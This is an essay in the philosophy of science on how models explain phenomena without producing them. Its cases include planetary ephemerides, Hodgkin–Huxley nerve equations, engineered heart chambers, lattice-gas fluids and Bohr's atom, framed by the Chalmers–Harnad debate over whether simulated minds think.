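# Causal Explanation and Causal Instantiation: When a Model Explains a Phenomenon Without Producing It

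## Explaining a phenomenon and producing it

A scientific model gives a causal explanation of a phenomenon when it correctly shows what the phenomenon depends on. It is a causal instantiation of the phenomenon when it has the relevant causes itself, so that the phenomenon happens in the model. Most models in science explain without instantiating, and in most sciences, though not in the philosophy of mind, nobody confuses the two. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that a system with the right computational structure would have a mind. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2012) replied that a computer model could explain a mind without being one. Their disagreement is easiest to follow in a case without minds, such as a computer model of the solar system.

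*The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441* (Park, Folkner and colleagues, 2021) describes two ephemerides, or records of where the heavenly bodies are at each moment, that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory produced. DE440 covers the years 1550 to 2650, and the less precise DE441 covers −13,200 to 17,191. According to a table in *Lunar Time Ephemeris LTE440* (2025), DE440 includes the Sun, the eight planets, the Moon, Pluto, 343 asteroids, and 30 objects and a ring in the Kuiper belt beyond Neptune. It also accounts for the slightly nonspherical shapes of the Sun, Earth and Moon, and for the pressure of sunlight.

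A program that simulates the motion of the planets stores a mass, a position and a velocity for each body. It uses the masses and positions to calculate how strongly each body pulls on every other. A body of mass m produces an acceleration of Gm/d² at distance d, where G is the gravitational constant. The program adds up the pulls on each body, updates its velocity, moves its position slightly, and repeats the calculation. The output is a long list of numbers that astronomers read as positions in the sky, and these closely match where the planets are. But nothing in the computer travels along an orbit, and nothing in it attracts anything else, apart from the negligible gravity that any object of the same weight has.

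### Mars with its mass set to zero

The phenomenon is the regular occurrence that someone wants to explain, here the motion of the planets. The target is the real system in which it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes the target system as the selected part of the world that a model represents, and the model as whatever does the representing, such as an equation, a scale model on a bench, or a running program.

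A system's causal structure consists of its relevant variables and how each would change if others changed. In the solar system, the variables include the planets' masses and distances, and the causal structure includes the fact that a heavier Mars would pull harder on Earth. An intervention is a change that someone makes directly to one variable to see what else changes. Astronomers can intervene on a model of Mars, though not on Mars itself.

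Kane, Vervoort and Horner (2025), in *The Dependence of Earth Milankovitch Cycles on Martian Mass*, simulated how the mass of Mars affects slow cycles in Earth's orbit and tilt, which help set the timing of the ice ages. Earth's orbit becomes more and less elongated in a cycle of about 405,000 years and in a "grand cycle" of about 2.4 million years. They ran 22 simulations of the solar system, each covering 100 million years in one-day steps, and changed only the mass of Mars. They raised it from zero to twice its real value in steps of a tenth of that value, and did one further run at ten times the real value. The grand cycle vanished without Mars and shortened to about 1.4 million years when Mars had twice its real mass. The 405,000-year cycle appeared in every run, though its period fell to roughly 340,000 years when Mars had ten times its real mass.

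These results explain the cycles by showing what each one depends on. Every planet's oval orbit slowly swivels around the Sun. In the run with the real Mars, the swivelling associated with Mars takes about 72,500 years per turn and the swivelling associated with Earth about 74,800, so the two drift out of step and back again roughly every 2.4 million years. Removing Mars removes one of these two motions, so this cycle disappears. The 405,000-year cycle remains because it comes from Venus and Jupiter in the same way.

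Nobody can compare the run without Mars with a real solar system that lacks Mars. Confidence in that run comes from the run with Mars's real mass, which reproduced the cycles that geologists find in rock layers and astronomers found in earlier calculations, and from the law of gravitation being the same in all the runs. The simulations in *The Dynamical Consequences of a Super-Earth in the Solar System* (2023) depend even more on that law, because they add a hypothetical planet of one to ten Earth masses between Mars and Jupiter. At three times Earth's distance from the Sun, the planet has little effect, but slightly further out it makes Mercury's orbit unstable, and at certain distances it can eject the ice giants from the solar system.

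Predicting a phenomenon requires less than this, because one can state correctly what someone will observe without knowing the causes. If a publisher printed DE440's positions as a book, the book would predict where the planets will be as well as the program does. But a reader could not adjust anything in the book to find out how the planets would move if Mars were lighter. A causal explanation has to state correctly what the phenomenon depends on and what would happen if those factors were different.

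A system causally instantiates a phenomenon when it has the causal structure that brings the phenomenon about, and the phenomenon therefore occurs. When Kane and colleagues set the mass of Mars to zero, they changed a number in a file without removing a planet or changing any real orbit.

### Three meanings of "reproduce"

People naturally say that these models reproduce the planets' orbits, and the word covers at least three different achievements.

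Saying that a model reproduces a phenomenon may mean only that its numbers match the measurements. The calculated orbits in DE440, a planetary ephemeris, match because they were fitted to observations, including radio tracking of the spacecraft Juno at Jupiter and Cassini at Saturn.

Producing a phenomenon may mean simulating it, that is, generating a series of states that stand for the successive states of the target. In *Exploring Minds*, the philosopher Hajo Greif (2019) adopts Stephan Hartmann's definition of a simulation as something that "imitates one process by another process". A program can match the target's behaviour without simulating the process behind it, and it can simulate the process without matching the behaviour. Greif points to a 1963 anthology of early work on artificial intelligence, whose editors put two kinds of program in separate parts of the book. Some programs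 carried out intellectual tasks by whatever means worked, while others imitated the steps of human thinking without aiming to make the behaviour look human.

Saying that a model reproduces a phenomenon may also mean that the model produces the phenomenon itself. A model that reproduced an orbit in this sense would contain one body orbiting another.

Chalmers and Harnad disagree over whether a computer that simulated thinking would actually think. Both accept that a computer could simulate the processes behind thinking, since it can simulate nearly any process to a close approximation. In a 2001 online exchange about Chalmers's work, Harnad complained that the word "simulate" is equivocal because it allows the easy question of whether a computer can model thinking to replace the question of whether a computer can think. Harnad's later *Appearance and Reality* gives the example of a program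 that simulates a coconut. Users can systematically read the program's symbols as the properties of a coconut and test those properties against a real one. With a headset and gloves, a person could even seem to pick the coconut up, but there would still be no coconut.

### Harnad's formulation

The main contrast in the 2012 article is between mirroring a causal structure formally and having it physically. A model mirrors its target formally when its symbols, and the rules for manipulating them, have systematic counterparts in the target. Harnad writes that such a model can have everything "a full causal explanation" of its target requires and still not be "a causal instantiation". To be one, the model must physically have the relevant causal properties.

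Harnad's simplest example is the equation of a circle, x² + y² = r². If r is 5, the point (3, 4) satisfies the equation because 9 + 16 = 25. The points on the circle are the only ones that satisfy it. The equation therefore describes the circle's shape completely, but the equation itself is a row of letters and numerals and is not round.

A simulated furnace can heat a simulated house but not a real one. A large enough computer running the simulation could warm a room, but the heat would come from current running through the chips, not from the simulated flames, and it would be the same if the program simulated a refrigerator. Harnad makes the corresponding point about planets. A computer running a planetary simulation has a causal structure of its own, but it is the wrong one for planetary motion, because circuits executing an algorithm obey different equations from those that planets obey.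 Harnad argues that a virtual-reality display of planets circling the Sun doesn't change this, since the viewer only has to take off the goggles to see that no planets are moving there.

A synthetic heart pumps blood, while a computer simulation of a heart, however exact, pumps nothing, or as Harnad puts it, pumps "symbolic blood". So an instance of a phenomenon can be made of different materials from the original, but it must have the causal powers that the phenomenon consists in, which for pumping means the power to push a liquid. Chalmers accepts cases like this, and grants that a simulated flight is not a flight and that simulated digestion digests nothing.

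### The four combinations

A system can have either property without the other, or both, or neither.

| | The phenomenon occurs in the system | The phenomenon does not occur in the system |
|---|---|---|
| **The system explains the phenomenon** | A synthetic heart chamber that engineers built to test a theory of pumping | A computer model of the solar system |
| **The system does not explain the phenomenon** | A living heart that nobody yet understands | A curve fitted to a record of heartbeats |

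The chamber in the top left corner has been built. The heart's muscle fibres wind around it in a helix, so it wrings itself out as it contracts. In 1969 E. A. Sallin calculated that this arrangement should expel more blood than hoops of muscle would. The idea is difficult to test in living hearts because those with misaligned fibres are usually diseased, with altered proteins and metabolism as well, and it is hard to tell which change does the damage. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Recreating the heart's helical structure-function relationship with focused rotary jet spinning* by building the chambers themselves. They spun gelatin fibres into small models of the left ventricle, some with the fibres in hoops and others in a helix, and seeded them with heart muscle cells taken from newborn rats or grown from human stem cells. The chambers began to beat on their own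 after three to five days.

The eight helical chambers expelled on average 3.3% of their volume at each beat and the eight hooped ones 1.6%. The helical chambers also twisted about four times as far. After Chang and colleagues adjusted for how strongly the tissue contracted, the advantage of the helix agreed with the 54 to 64% that Sallin's theory predicts. They varied fibre angle as Kane and colleagues varied the mass of Mars, but they did so in physical chambers that expelled real fluid.

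How well the chambers instantiate a phenomenon depends on which phenomenon one has in mind. They pump, so they instantiate pumping, but they do not instantiate the performance of a healthy heart, which expels more than half its volume. Chang and colleagues calculate that a chamber with a single fibre angle would expel only about 43% even at full contraction, a figure typical of borderline heart failure. A single chamber beating in a dish would also explain rather little, because the explanation comes from the comparison between the two designs and the theory that predicted the difference.

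Whether a system instantiates a phenomenon depends only on the system, but whether it explains the phenomenon also depends on what people have managed to do with it. Living hearts, for example, pumped blood long before anyone could use them to explain how the heart works. The English physician William Harvey, whose book on the heart appeared in 1628, opened living animals to watch their hearts beat, but the movement was too quick to follow. He could not reliably tell contraction from expansion, and he almost came to believe that "the motion of the heart was only to be comprehended by God". He then watched slower hearts, those of frogs, fishes and mammals near death, and saw that the heart strikes the chest as it contracts and empties. The accepted view was that the heart was filling at that moment.

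A fitted curve neither explains a phenomenon nor produces it. For example, a sum of enough waves of different heights and lengths can match a few minutes of arterial pressure readings as closely as anyone likes. If the pulse stays regular, the curve will also predict the next beat. But no wave in the sum corresponds to a valve or a strip of muscle, so altering one doesn't show what a leaking valve would do. Philosophers of science call such models phenomenological, one of the many kinds that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes.

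Anyone can check whether a system heats a house or pumps blood, rather than only modelling the process, by feeling whether the house is warm or measuring the flow from the chamber. Cognition is disputed because nobody can check it this way. Outsiders can observe a creature's behaviour and brain activity, but Harnad argues that only the thinker can observe whether thinking feels like anything. If a computer answered every question as a person would, it might be matching human behaviour, simulating the processes behind it, or thinking, and an observer would see the same answers in each case. Chalmers holds that the right pattern of causes is enough for a mind, whatever the parts are made of, while Harnad suspects that feeling is more like heating, which a simulation can explain without producing.

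## How a model explains causes it does not contain

Kane and colleagues could find out how Mars affects Earth's orbital cycles because their program let them change Mars and see what followed. The philosopher James Woodward (1997) based a general account of explanation on questions of this kind, which he calls "what if things had been different" questions. On his account, an explanation has to answer these questions as well as show why people should have expected the outcome.

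Philosophers call this account interventionism. An intervention must change one factor and leave all others alone, so that any effect on the outcome comes through that factor. Many reliable regularities do not survive such interventions. A falling barometer goes with a coming storm, but smashing every barometer would not stop the storm. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, contrast the barometer with a balloon that pops because someone has been warming it with a hairdryer. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas (R is a constant), and this regularity does survive an intervention. If a slack balloon holds 3.0 litres at 300 kelvin, warming the gas to 330 kelvin at the same pressure will expand it to 3.3 litres. If the rubber cannot stretch that far, the balloon bursts.

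A student can work out with a pencil how a balloon would respond to warming, without warming one. A program can calculate the same answer, and an engineer in the 1950s would have used a slide rule. In each case, every change someone might make to the gas has a matching change in the model, and the model's result matches what the gas would do. An explanation needs only this matching, so it doesn't matter what the model is made of. A slide rule does depend on causes of its own, because its strips must be rigid and accurately marked. But their rigidity only makes the answer reliable and has nothing to do with why gases expand.

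### The squid's nerve impulse

Philosophers who argue about explanation in neuroscience often return to the model in Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, which calculates the nerve impulse from measurements on the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre thick. The inside of the fibre is electrically negative at rest. Huxley (2002) recalled that when he and Hodgkin first put an electrode into one, in 1939, they measured about −45 millivolts at rest and about +40 at the peak of an impulse. Sodium ions are more concentrated outside the fibre and potassium ions inside, so sodium tends to flow in and potassium out whenever the membrane lets them through.

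The model's main equation gives the total current I through a square centimetre of membrane:

I = C·dV/dt + gK·n⁴·(V − VK) + gNa·m³h·(V − VNa) + gL·(V − VL)

V is the voltage inside the fibre, counted from its resting value. (Hodgkin and Huxley counted it with the opposite sign, and the form here is the modern one.)

| Term | What carries the current | Values for the squid axon |
|---|---|---|
| C·dV/dt | Charge that builds up on the membrane | C = 1 µF/cm² |
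| gK·n⁴·(V − VK) | Potassium ions | gK = 36 mS/cm², VK = −12 mV |
| gNa·m³h·(V − VNa) | Sodium ions | gNa = 120 mS/cm², VNa = +115 mV |
| gL·(V − VL) | Chloride and other ions that leak through | gL = 0.3 mS/cm², VL = +10.6 mV |

The membrane stores charge as a capacitor does, and the first term is the current that changes that charge. Each of the other terms multiplies a conductance, which measures how easily the ions get through, by the difference between the voltage and the level at which that ion's net flow would stop. For sodium that level is far above rest, so sodium flows in and raises the voltage. For potassium it is a little below rest, so potassium flows out and lowers the voltage. The variables n, m and h run from 0 to 1 and set what fraction of the maximum conductance is available at a given moment. When the voltage rises, m soon grows and lets sodium in, while h shrinks more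 slowly and shuts the sodium off, and n grows slowly and lets potassium out.

Each of the three obeys an equation of the same form. The one for potassium is

dn/dt = αn·(1 − n) − βn·n

Hodgkin and Huxley gave this a physical interpretation. Suppose that potassium can cross at a spot in the membrane only when four similar charged particles are in a certain position. Then n is the proportion of particles in position, αn is the rate at which the others move in, βn is the rate at which those in position move out, and n⁴ is the chance that all four are in position at once. The rates depend only on the voltage: αn = 0.01(10 − V)/(e^((10−V)/10) − 1) and βn = 0.125e^(−V/80), both per millisecond. At rest they are 0.058 and 0.125. The two movements balance when n is 0.058/(0.058 + 0.125), or 0.32, so n⁴ is about 0.01 and potassium conductance is about one per cent of its maximum. Holding the voltage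 25 millivolts higher changes the rates to 0.193 and 0.091, and n rises towards 0.68 with a time constant of about 3.5 milliseconds. Potassium conductance reaches about twenty times its resting value.

Hodgkin and Huxley based these formulas on experiments in which no impulse occurred. They used a feedback circuit called a voltage clamp to hold the membrane at a chosen voltage while they recorded the current, and they varied the sodium in the surrounding water to separate the sodium current from the potassium current. They fitted their formulas to these records and then worked out what the equations implied for a fibre whose voltage was free to change.

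One such question is what would happen if the shock that starts an impulse were a millivolt weaker. Just after a shock of 7 millivolts, n, m and h still have their resting values. Potassium carries 0.37 × (7 + 12), or about 7.0 microamperes per square centimetre, out of the fibre, while sodium and the leak each carry about 1.1 microamperes in. The net outward current of 4.7 microamperes lowers the voltage at 4.7 millivolts per millisecond, so the fibre seems about to return to rest. But m responds more than twenty times as fast as n or h, and as it grows the sodium current overtakes the others and the voltage rises into a full impulse. When Hodgkin and Huxley began the calculation at 6 millivolts instead, the sodium current did not grow fast enough and the voltage subsided. The real fibre also had a sharp threshold, though its voltage could sink only to about 8 millivolts above rest and still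 recover into an impulse, compared with about 6 in the calculation.

The equations also reproduced a stranger result. If someone holds a fibre well below its resting voltage for a while and then releases it, the fibre fires, although nobody has pushed its voltage above rest. In the calculation this happens because the low voltage has reduced the potassium conductance and made more of the sodium conductance available, and neither effect wears off at once. The calculated fibre fired when released from 30 millivolts below rest, and a real one fired when released from 26.5.

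Hodgkin and Huxley obtained the formula √(K·a/(2·R·C)) for the speed of the impulse, where K is a constant that depends only on the membrane, a is the fibre's radius, R is the resistivity of the material inside and C is the membrane's capacitance per unit area. With K at 10.47 per millisecond and the other values measured on one fibre, the formula gives 18.8 metres per second. The impulse in that fibre travelled at 21.2 metres per second. The formula also predicts that a fibre with a quarter of the radius and the same membrane would carry the impulse at half the speed.

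### Working it out by hand

Huxley did the calculations on a hand-operated machine. For each step, he guessed the next voltage and the next n from the trend of their last few values. He looked up the rates αn and βn in a table with an entry for every millivolt, then used them to calculate how fast n was changing and a corrected value of n. If this differed from his guess, he repeated the calculation until the value settled. He did the same for m and h, then put all three into the main equation to get a corrected voltage. Each step covered about a hundredth of a millisecond at the start, two hundredths while the voltage was rising, and up to a millisecond in the small oscillations after the impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley kept the voltage to the nearest microvolt.

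A travelling impulse is harder to calculate, because the voltage varies along the fibre as well as in time. Hodgkin and Huxley assumed that the impulse kept its shape and moved at a constant speed, leaving only the speed unknown, and they guessed a value for it. The calculated voltage eventually went towards infinity in one direction if the guess was too low, and in the other if it was too high. They adjusted the guess and started again, looking for the speed that brought the voltage back to rest. Even for impulses that stay in place, they stopped halfway down the falling phase in two of the three calculations shown with the first results, "because of the labour involved".

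Huxley's calculations on a hand-cranked machine produced columns of figures and a curve that closely resembled a recorded nerve impulse. No ions crossed a membrane in the process, but that does not count against the equations as an explanation of why the squid's nerve fires.

### Two fingers and the mapping requirement

Interventionism by itself leaves open how much of the inside of a system a model has to get right. For neuroscience, Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, gave a strict answer, the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. It concerns the mechanism behind a phenomenon, meaning the parts whose organised activity brings the phenomenon about, and it has two clauses:

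- The variables in the model have to correspond to something in that mechanism: its parts, what they do, their properties, or the way they fit together.
- The dependencies between the variables, which are often equations, have to correspond to causal relations between the parts.

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins have since extended the requirement to artificial neural networks. Siegel and Craver insist that a model can satisfy the requirement without including every detail of the mechanism, and that adding detail does not automatically make a model explain more.

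One of Kaplan and Craver's cases is a model that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. People can waggle their two index fingers in a mirror pattern, both inward and then both outward, or in parallel, both to the left and then both to the right. If they start in parallel and speed up, at some pace the fingers flip into the mirror pattern. People who start in the mirror pattern stay in it. The model describes this with a single variable φ, the relative phase of the fingers, which is 0° in the mirror pattern and 180° in the parallel one:

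dφ/dt = −a·sin φ − 2b·sin 2φ

Near 180°, a small deviation δ changes at the rate (a − 4b)·δ. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the rate is −δ, so the deviation shrinks toward zero and the fingers stay parallel. With b = 0.2, the rate is +0.2δ, so the deviation grows until the fingers switch to the mirror pattern. The modellers assume that the ratio of b to a falls as the pace rises, and the switch happens when the ratio drops below a quarter. Near 0°, the rate is −(a + 4b)·δ, which is negative at any pace, so the mirror pattern stays stable.

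No symbol in this model stands for a muscle, a nerve or a region of the brain. The phase φ is a feature of the behaviour to be explained, and Haken, Kelso and Bunz chose a and b so that the model would reproduce the flip. The model therefore fails the first clause, and because it represents no parts for its dependencies to connect, it also fails the second. Kaplan and Craver hold that such a model redescribes the phenomenon. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) uses the term "global models" for models that relate a system's inputs to its outputs by one principle and treat the system itself as a black box. She reports that mechanists, the school to which Kaplan and Craver belong, judge these models unexplanatory for most of the biology they care about.

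### Is a good prediction already an explanation?

Defenders of the finger model reply that it does far more than summarise the data that went into it. In the model, a disturbed parallel pattern recovers at a rate of 4b − a, which shrinks towards zero as the flip approaches. So just before the flip the fingers should wobble more and take longer to recover from a nudge, and Kelso and other experimenters later found both effects. Two people sitting side by side, each swinging a leg and keeping time by watching the other, also flip from one pattern into the other as the pace rises, although no nerve connects them. The defenders argue that a model that correctly forecasts what will happen in untried conditions has done what people ask of an explanation. Gervais (2015), in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, lists Tim van Gelder, Anthony Chemero,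 Michael Silberstein and Joel Walmsley among those who tie explanation to prediction in this way. Kaplan and Craver call this view predictivism.

The mechanists' answer starts from the barometer, which predicts storms well but doesn't explain them. Huxley's own early work is a better example. Between 1946 and 1948, before the voltage clamp, he computed fourteen impulses by hand from ideas he and Hodgkin had about how ions might cross the membrane. Their favourite was that sodium crosses attached to a carrier molecule that dissolves in the membrane's fat. Several of the impulses had much the right shape, and one travelled at 18.4 metres per second. Voltage clamp experiments then showed that the idea was wrong, because empty carriers turning over in the membrane would have produced a current of their own, and there was none. Huxley concluded that a simulation with plausible results is no evidence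 that the theory behind it is correct.

Despite the carrier story, defenders of the finger model can still appeal to Woodward. Setting a faster metronome is an intervention on a person's pace, and the model correctly predicts the result. This counts as explanatory information by the interventionist standard, which Craver accepts. Siegel and Craver respond by asking what the model is supposed to explain. The gas law and the hairdryer together give a good causal explanation of why this balloon popped, even though the law contains nothing about molecules. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only states that fact more exactly. Using it to answer that question is like saying that a sleeping pill works by its "dormitive virtue". Siegel and Craver apply the mapping requirement only to questions of the second kind, which ask how the inside of a system produces its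 behaviour.

Siegel and Craver treat models of perception in the same way. Michael Rescorla had argued that mechanists must dismiss Bayesian models, and that this is a mistake. In these models, the visual system combines the light reaching the eye with expectations from past experience to estimate what is in front of it. Siegel and Craver reply that such a model can explain why someone sees a green circle on a particular occasion, by citing the light and the expectations. But it does not explain why the visual system comes close to following Bayes' rule, which would take an account of what the neurons do.

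The distinction also leads to a less severe verdict on the finger model than the one reached in 2011. If a woman's fingers switched pattern because she sped up, the model supports that explanation, but it does not explain why human hands obey the equation. Gervais agrees with the mechanists that prediction, counterfactual support and the unification of different cases are not enough to make a non-mechanistic model explanatory, but argues that such a model may still give understanding, in the sense that scientists can see roughly how the system will behave without doing the calculation. Anyone who pictures a ball in a valley that slowly flattens out understands why the parallel pattern gives way. This understanding has some value, but it is an understanding of the equation, and it would be just as good if the hands worked in a quite different way.

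### What Hodgkin and Huxley could explain in 1952

The same division bears on a dispute about the nerve impulse. In 1952 nobody knew how ions got through the membrane. Biologists later established that they pass through ion channels, proteins with a pore that opens and closes with the voltage. Huxley admitted that he and Hodgkin felt stupid for not having thought of this during their early speculations. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, a history of the field, notes that Hodgkin and Huxley never mentioned channels in their 1952 papers and did not commit to any structure.

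Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, used the 1952 model to illustrate how a model can be useful without explaining. In a later article, *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, Craver added that Hodgkin and Huxley themselves denied having an explanation. Both those who call the model explanatory and those who deny it can quote the 1952 paper. Hodgkin and Huxley warn readers not to take the good agreement as evidence that the equations are "anything more than an empirical description" of how the permeability changes over time, and they expect that equations of a very different form would have done as well. For instance, they used the fourth power of n because a fifth or sixth, though it might have fitted better, was not worth the extra complication. Yet in the next paragraph they call permeability changes of the kind they had measured "a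 sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena that the equations fit.

Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, argues that Craver has misread Hodgkin and Huxley, and that their model is causal and, in an important sense, explanatory. Levy (2014), in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?*, holds that the model leaves out the molecules on purpose, and so explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many small events. Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, takes an intermediate position, arguing that the model can answer some questions about how impulses would change but none about interventions on the underlying mechanism.

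Hodgkin and Huxley's two paragraphs are consistent if they concern different phenomena. One is the impulse, the sudden rise and fall of the voltage. The model's terms for sodium current, potassium current and stored charge correspond to real processes at the membrane, which experiments could check separately from the shape of the impulse. Richard Keynes and P. R. Lewis had measured how much sodium a fibre gains and how much potassium it loses with each impulse, and the model's calculated amounts agreed well with their measurements. The other phenomenon is the way the conductances depend on voltage. The model had only fitted formulas for this, along with a picture of moving particles that Hodgkin and Huxley thought unlikely to be correct. So in 1952 they could explain why the nerve fires, but not why its membrane lets sodium through when the voltage rises. Craver is therefore right about the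 conductances, and Pence and Levy have the stronger argument about the impulse.

In both cases, the verdict is independent of what the model is made of. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations lacked an account of the channels. Biologists supplied one by studying squid and other animals, and the equations did not have to conduct electricity for the explanation to improve. Even under the mapping requirement, the strictest condition in this debate, a model's variables and dependencies need only correspond to parts and causes in the target, and marks on paper can do that as well as anything else. A model may also omit or distort much of the mechanism and still answer a particular question correctly.

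A model that has the right causes can help people find an explanation. The heart chambers that Chang and colleagues built responded to the angle of their fibres whether or not anyone had an equation for the response, so the researchers could find the answer by measuring the tissue. The answer explains just as much when it is written down. When Harnad allows that a computer could carry a complete causal explanation of the mind, he allows only that its symbols could correspond correctly to what they describe. However good the explanation is, it does not show whether the computer's own causes are of the kind that produce a mind.

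## Models that explain while misdescribing the causes

The ideal gas law leaves out the container, so it holds for both a balloon and a steel tank. Physicists who derive the law from the motion of molecules also assume, falsely, that the molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. Philosophers of science call leaving things out abstraction, and deliberately stating something false idealization. Chirimuuta (2014) draws the distinction this way in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* and remarks that writers on models often confuse the two. They need separate defences because an abstract model can be true about what it includes, like a road map without trees. Anyone who claims that an idealized model explains something has to show how it can do so despite being false.

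Chirimuuta notes that a model satisfies David Kaplan's version of the mapping requirement if at least one of its variables or dependencies corresponds to something in the mechanism. But Kaplan also assumed that, other things being equal, every further correct detail improves the explanation. Several philosophers have replied with models that contain almost no correct detail and would explain less if more were added.

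### A fluid of hopping particles

A lattice gas is a crude model of a fluid in which particles move on a grid where every point has six neighbours. At each time step, every particle moves one step in the direction it faces. When particles collide and their momenta cancel out, each of them turns by 60 degrees. For example, two particles that meet head-on along a horizontal line leave in opposite directions along a slanted one. Collisions never change the number of particles or their total momentum.

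Close up, this looks like nothing in nature. But when physicists average over thousands of particles and many steps, the result closely resembles the flow of a real fluid, which the Navier–Stokes equations describe:

∂u/∂t = −(u·∇)u − (1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u  and  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ρ its density and ν its viscosity, and ∇ measures how a quantity changes from place to place. The equation on the left applies Newton's second law to a small parcel of fluid, which speeds up if the pressure behind it is higher than the pressure ahead and slows down if neighbouring fluid drags on it. The equation on the right requires fluid to enter and leave any region at the same rate. Physics Today (1986) explained that we should expect a match because the Navier–Stokes equations follow from a fluid's conservation laws, and the lattice gas has the right ones built in.

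When a lattice gas flows slowly along a channel, its speed follows a parabola, with the maximum in the middle and zero at the walls. Halfway from the middle to the wall it moves at 1 − (1/2)², or three quarters, of the top speed, as water would. But real molecules, unlike the model's particles, move in every direction and at many different speeds, and they are not confined to a grid.

In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued that accuracy is not what makes such a model explanatory. They asked why fluids with very different molecules flow alike, and why even a highly simplified model reproduces that flow. They answered using the renormalization group, a procedure from physics that removes fine detail step by step.

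The procedure is easiest to follow in a magnet, pictured as a grid of atoms that each point up or down. A physicist replaces every block of four atoms with one that points the way most of them did, settling ties at random, and shrinks the grid back to its old spacing. Five rounds reduce a grid of 1,048,576 atoms to 1,024. At the temperature where the magnet loses its magnetism, aligned patches come in every size, so the coarser grid has the same large-scale pattern as the original.

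Applying this kind of procedure to every possible fluid, real or invented, would bring many of them to the same end state, which further blurring does not change. Physicists say that these systems belong to one universality class. The differences between them disappear along the way, so they made no difference to the large-scale flow. Water and the lattice gas belong to the same class, and for Batterman and Rice this justifies using the lattice gas to understand water. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* makes the more general claim that scientists often explain a pattern with a simple model from the same class as the real systems, without looking for a mechanism that those systems share.

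Which details are irrelevant depends on the question. Water and molasses both obey the Navier–Stokes equations, but molasses is far more viscous because its molecules are different. Chen, Chen and Doolen point out in *How the Lattice Gas Model for the Navier-Stokes Equation Improves* that, at large scales, the original lattice gas matches the equations only after a density-dependent rescaling of time, viscosity and pressure, and that its pressure varies unphysically with velocity. They largely removed both faults by adding six particles that move at a second speed. The added detail helped because they wanted the model to behave like a fluid without corrections.

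### What the model and the water have in common

The philosopher Marc Lange replied in 2015 that Batterman and Rice still relied on the idea they were attacking, that a model explains by sharing features with its target. If a lattice gas and a river reach the same end state, they share that feature. Lange also pointed out that class membership is symmetrical, so if it lets the lattice gas explain the river, it should also let the river explain the lattice gas. But scientists don't explain simple models by appealing to messy real systems.

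*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defence of Batterman and Rice, answers the point about symmetry. Neither the river nor the lattice gas explains the other, because the thing to be explained is a pattern shared by all members of the class. Demonstrating that the differences between the members do not matter explains this pattern.

That answer does not explain why the pattern holds. The renormalization analysis shows that the members share three features: particles affect only their near neighbours, their number and total momentum stay constant, and the fluid behaves the same in every direction. Batterman and Rice hold that one must also explain why these features are necessary, why nothing else matters, and why such different fluids all have them.

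Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, rejects this demand with an everyday example. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly round. We can explain this without working out why colour makes no difference to rolling, or why apples and bowling balls are both round. If every feature in an explanation first needed its own explanation, almost no explanation would be complete.

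Fluids that lack one of the shared features are evidence for Povich's view. Many liquid crystals have rod-shaped molecules that tend to line up, so the fluid behaves differently in different directions, and the ordinary Navier–Stokes equations do not describe it accurately. An earlier lattice gas on a square grid conserved particles and momentum, but its flow also depended on direction relative to the grid. Changing to six directions removed that dependence. The shared symmetry therefore makes a difference in the sense that Woodward's account of explanation requires.

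Batterman and Rice's second example, the biologist R. A. Fisher's model of sex ratios, has a shared feature of the same kind. If sons are scarce, each son has better mating prospects than a daughter, so parents disposed to have sons will have more grandchildren, and sons become common again. The ratio settles at one to one if raising a son takes as many resources as raising a daughter. Species with very different mating habits have the same ratio because they all meet this condition, which Povich notes bees do not.

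So Lange and Povich are right that a model explains through the features it shares with real systems. But it takes something like the renormalization analysis to show that only a few features matter, and Povich accepts that this is how scientists discover which ones do. The lattice gas explains why fluids in general flow as they do. It shares with them only the features needed for that explanation, so it could not explain why molasses is thicker than water.

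### An orbit that no electron follows

The lattice gas at least has particles, as water does. The philosopher Alisa Bokulich holds that a model can explain even when its central element does not exist, and one of her examples is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. In Bohr's model, the electron circles the nucleus as a planet circles the Sun, but only certain orbits are possible. In the orbit numbered n, around a nucleus with Z units of charge, the electron's energy is

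E = −13.6·Z²/n² electronvolts

In Bohr's model, an atom gives off light when its electron drops to a lower orbit. In hydrogen, a drop from the third orbit to the second releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or 1.89 electronvolts. Light of that energy has a wavelength of 656 nanometres, where hydrogen has a strong red line. But according to the quantum mechanics of the 1920s, the electron has no definite path, and in its lowest state it has no orbital angular momentum.

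Bohr's model can nevertheless be used to work out what would happen if things were different. Doubling the charge of the nucleus should make each energy four times as large. Bohr used this to argue that certain lines others had attributed to hydrogen came from helium atoms that had lost one electron. When he allowed for the slight motion of the nucleus, the factor became 4.0016, which agreed with the measurements. The formula Johann Balmer fitted to hydrogen's lines in 1885 gave the same wavelengths for hydrogen, but it did not include the charge of the nucleus, so no one could use it to predict the effect of changing that charge.

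Bokulich concludes that the orbits are an explanatory fiction. She requires such a fiction to give the right numbers, and scientists must also have grounds for trusting it within a certain range. Modern physics supplies those grounds by showing when classical orbits are a good guide to quantum behaviour. Samuel Schindler has objected that if a better theory has to justify the fiction, it is hard to see how the fiction explains anything on its own.

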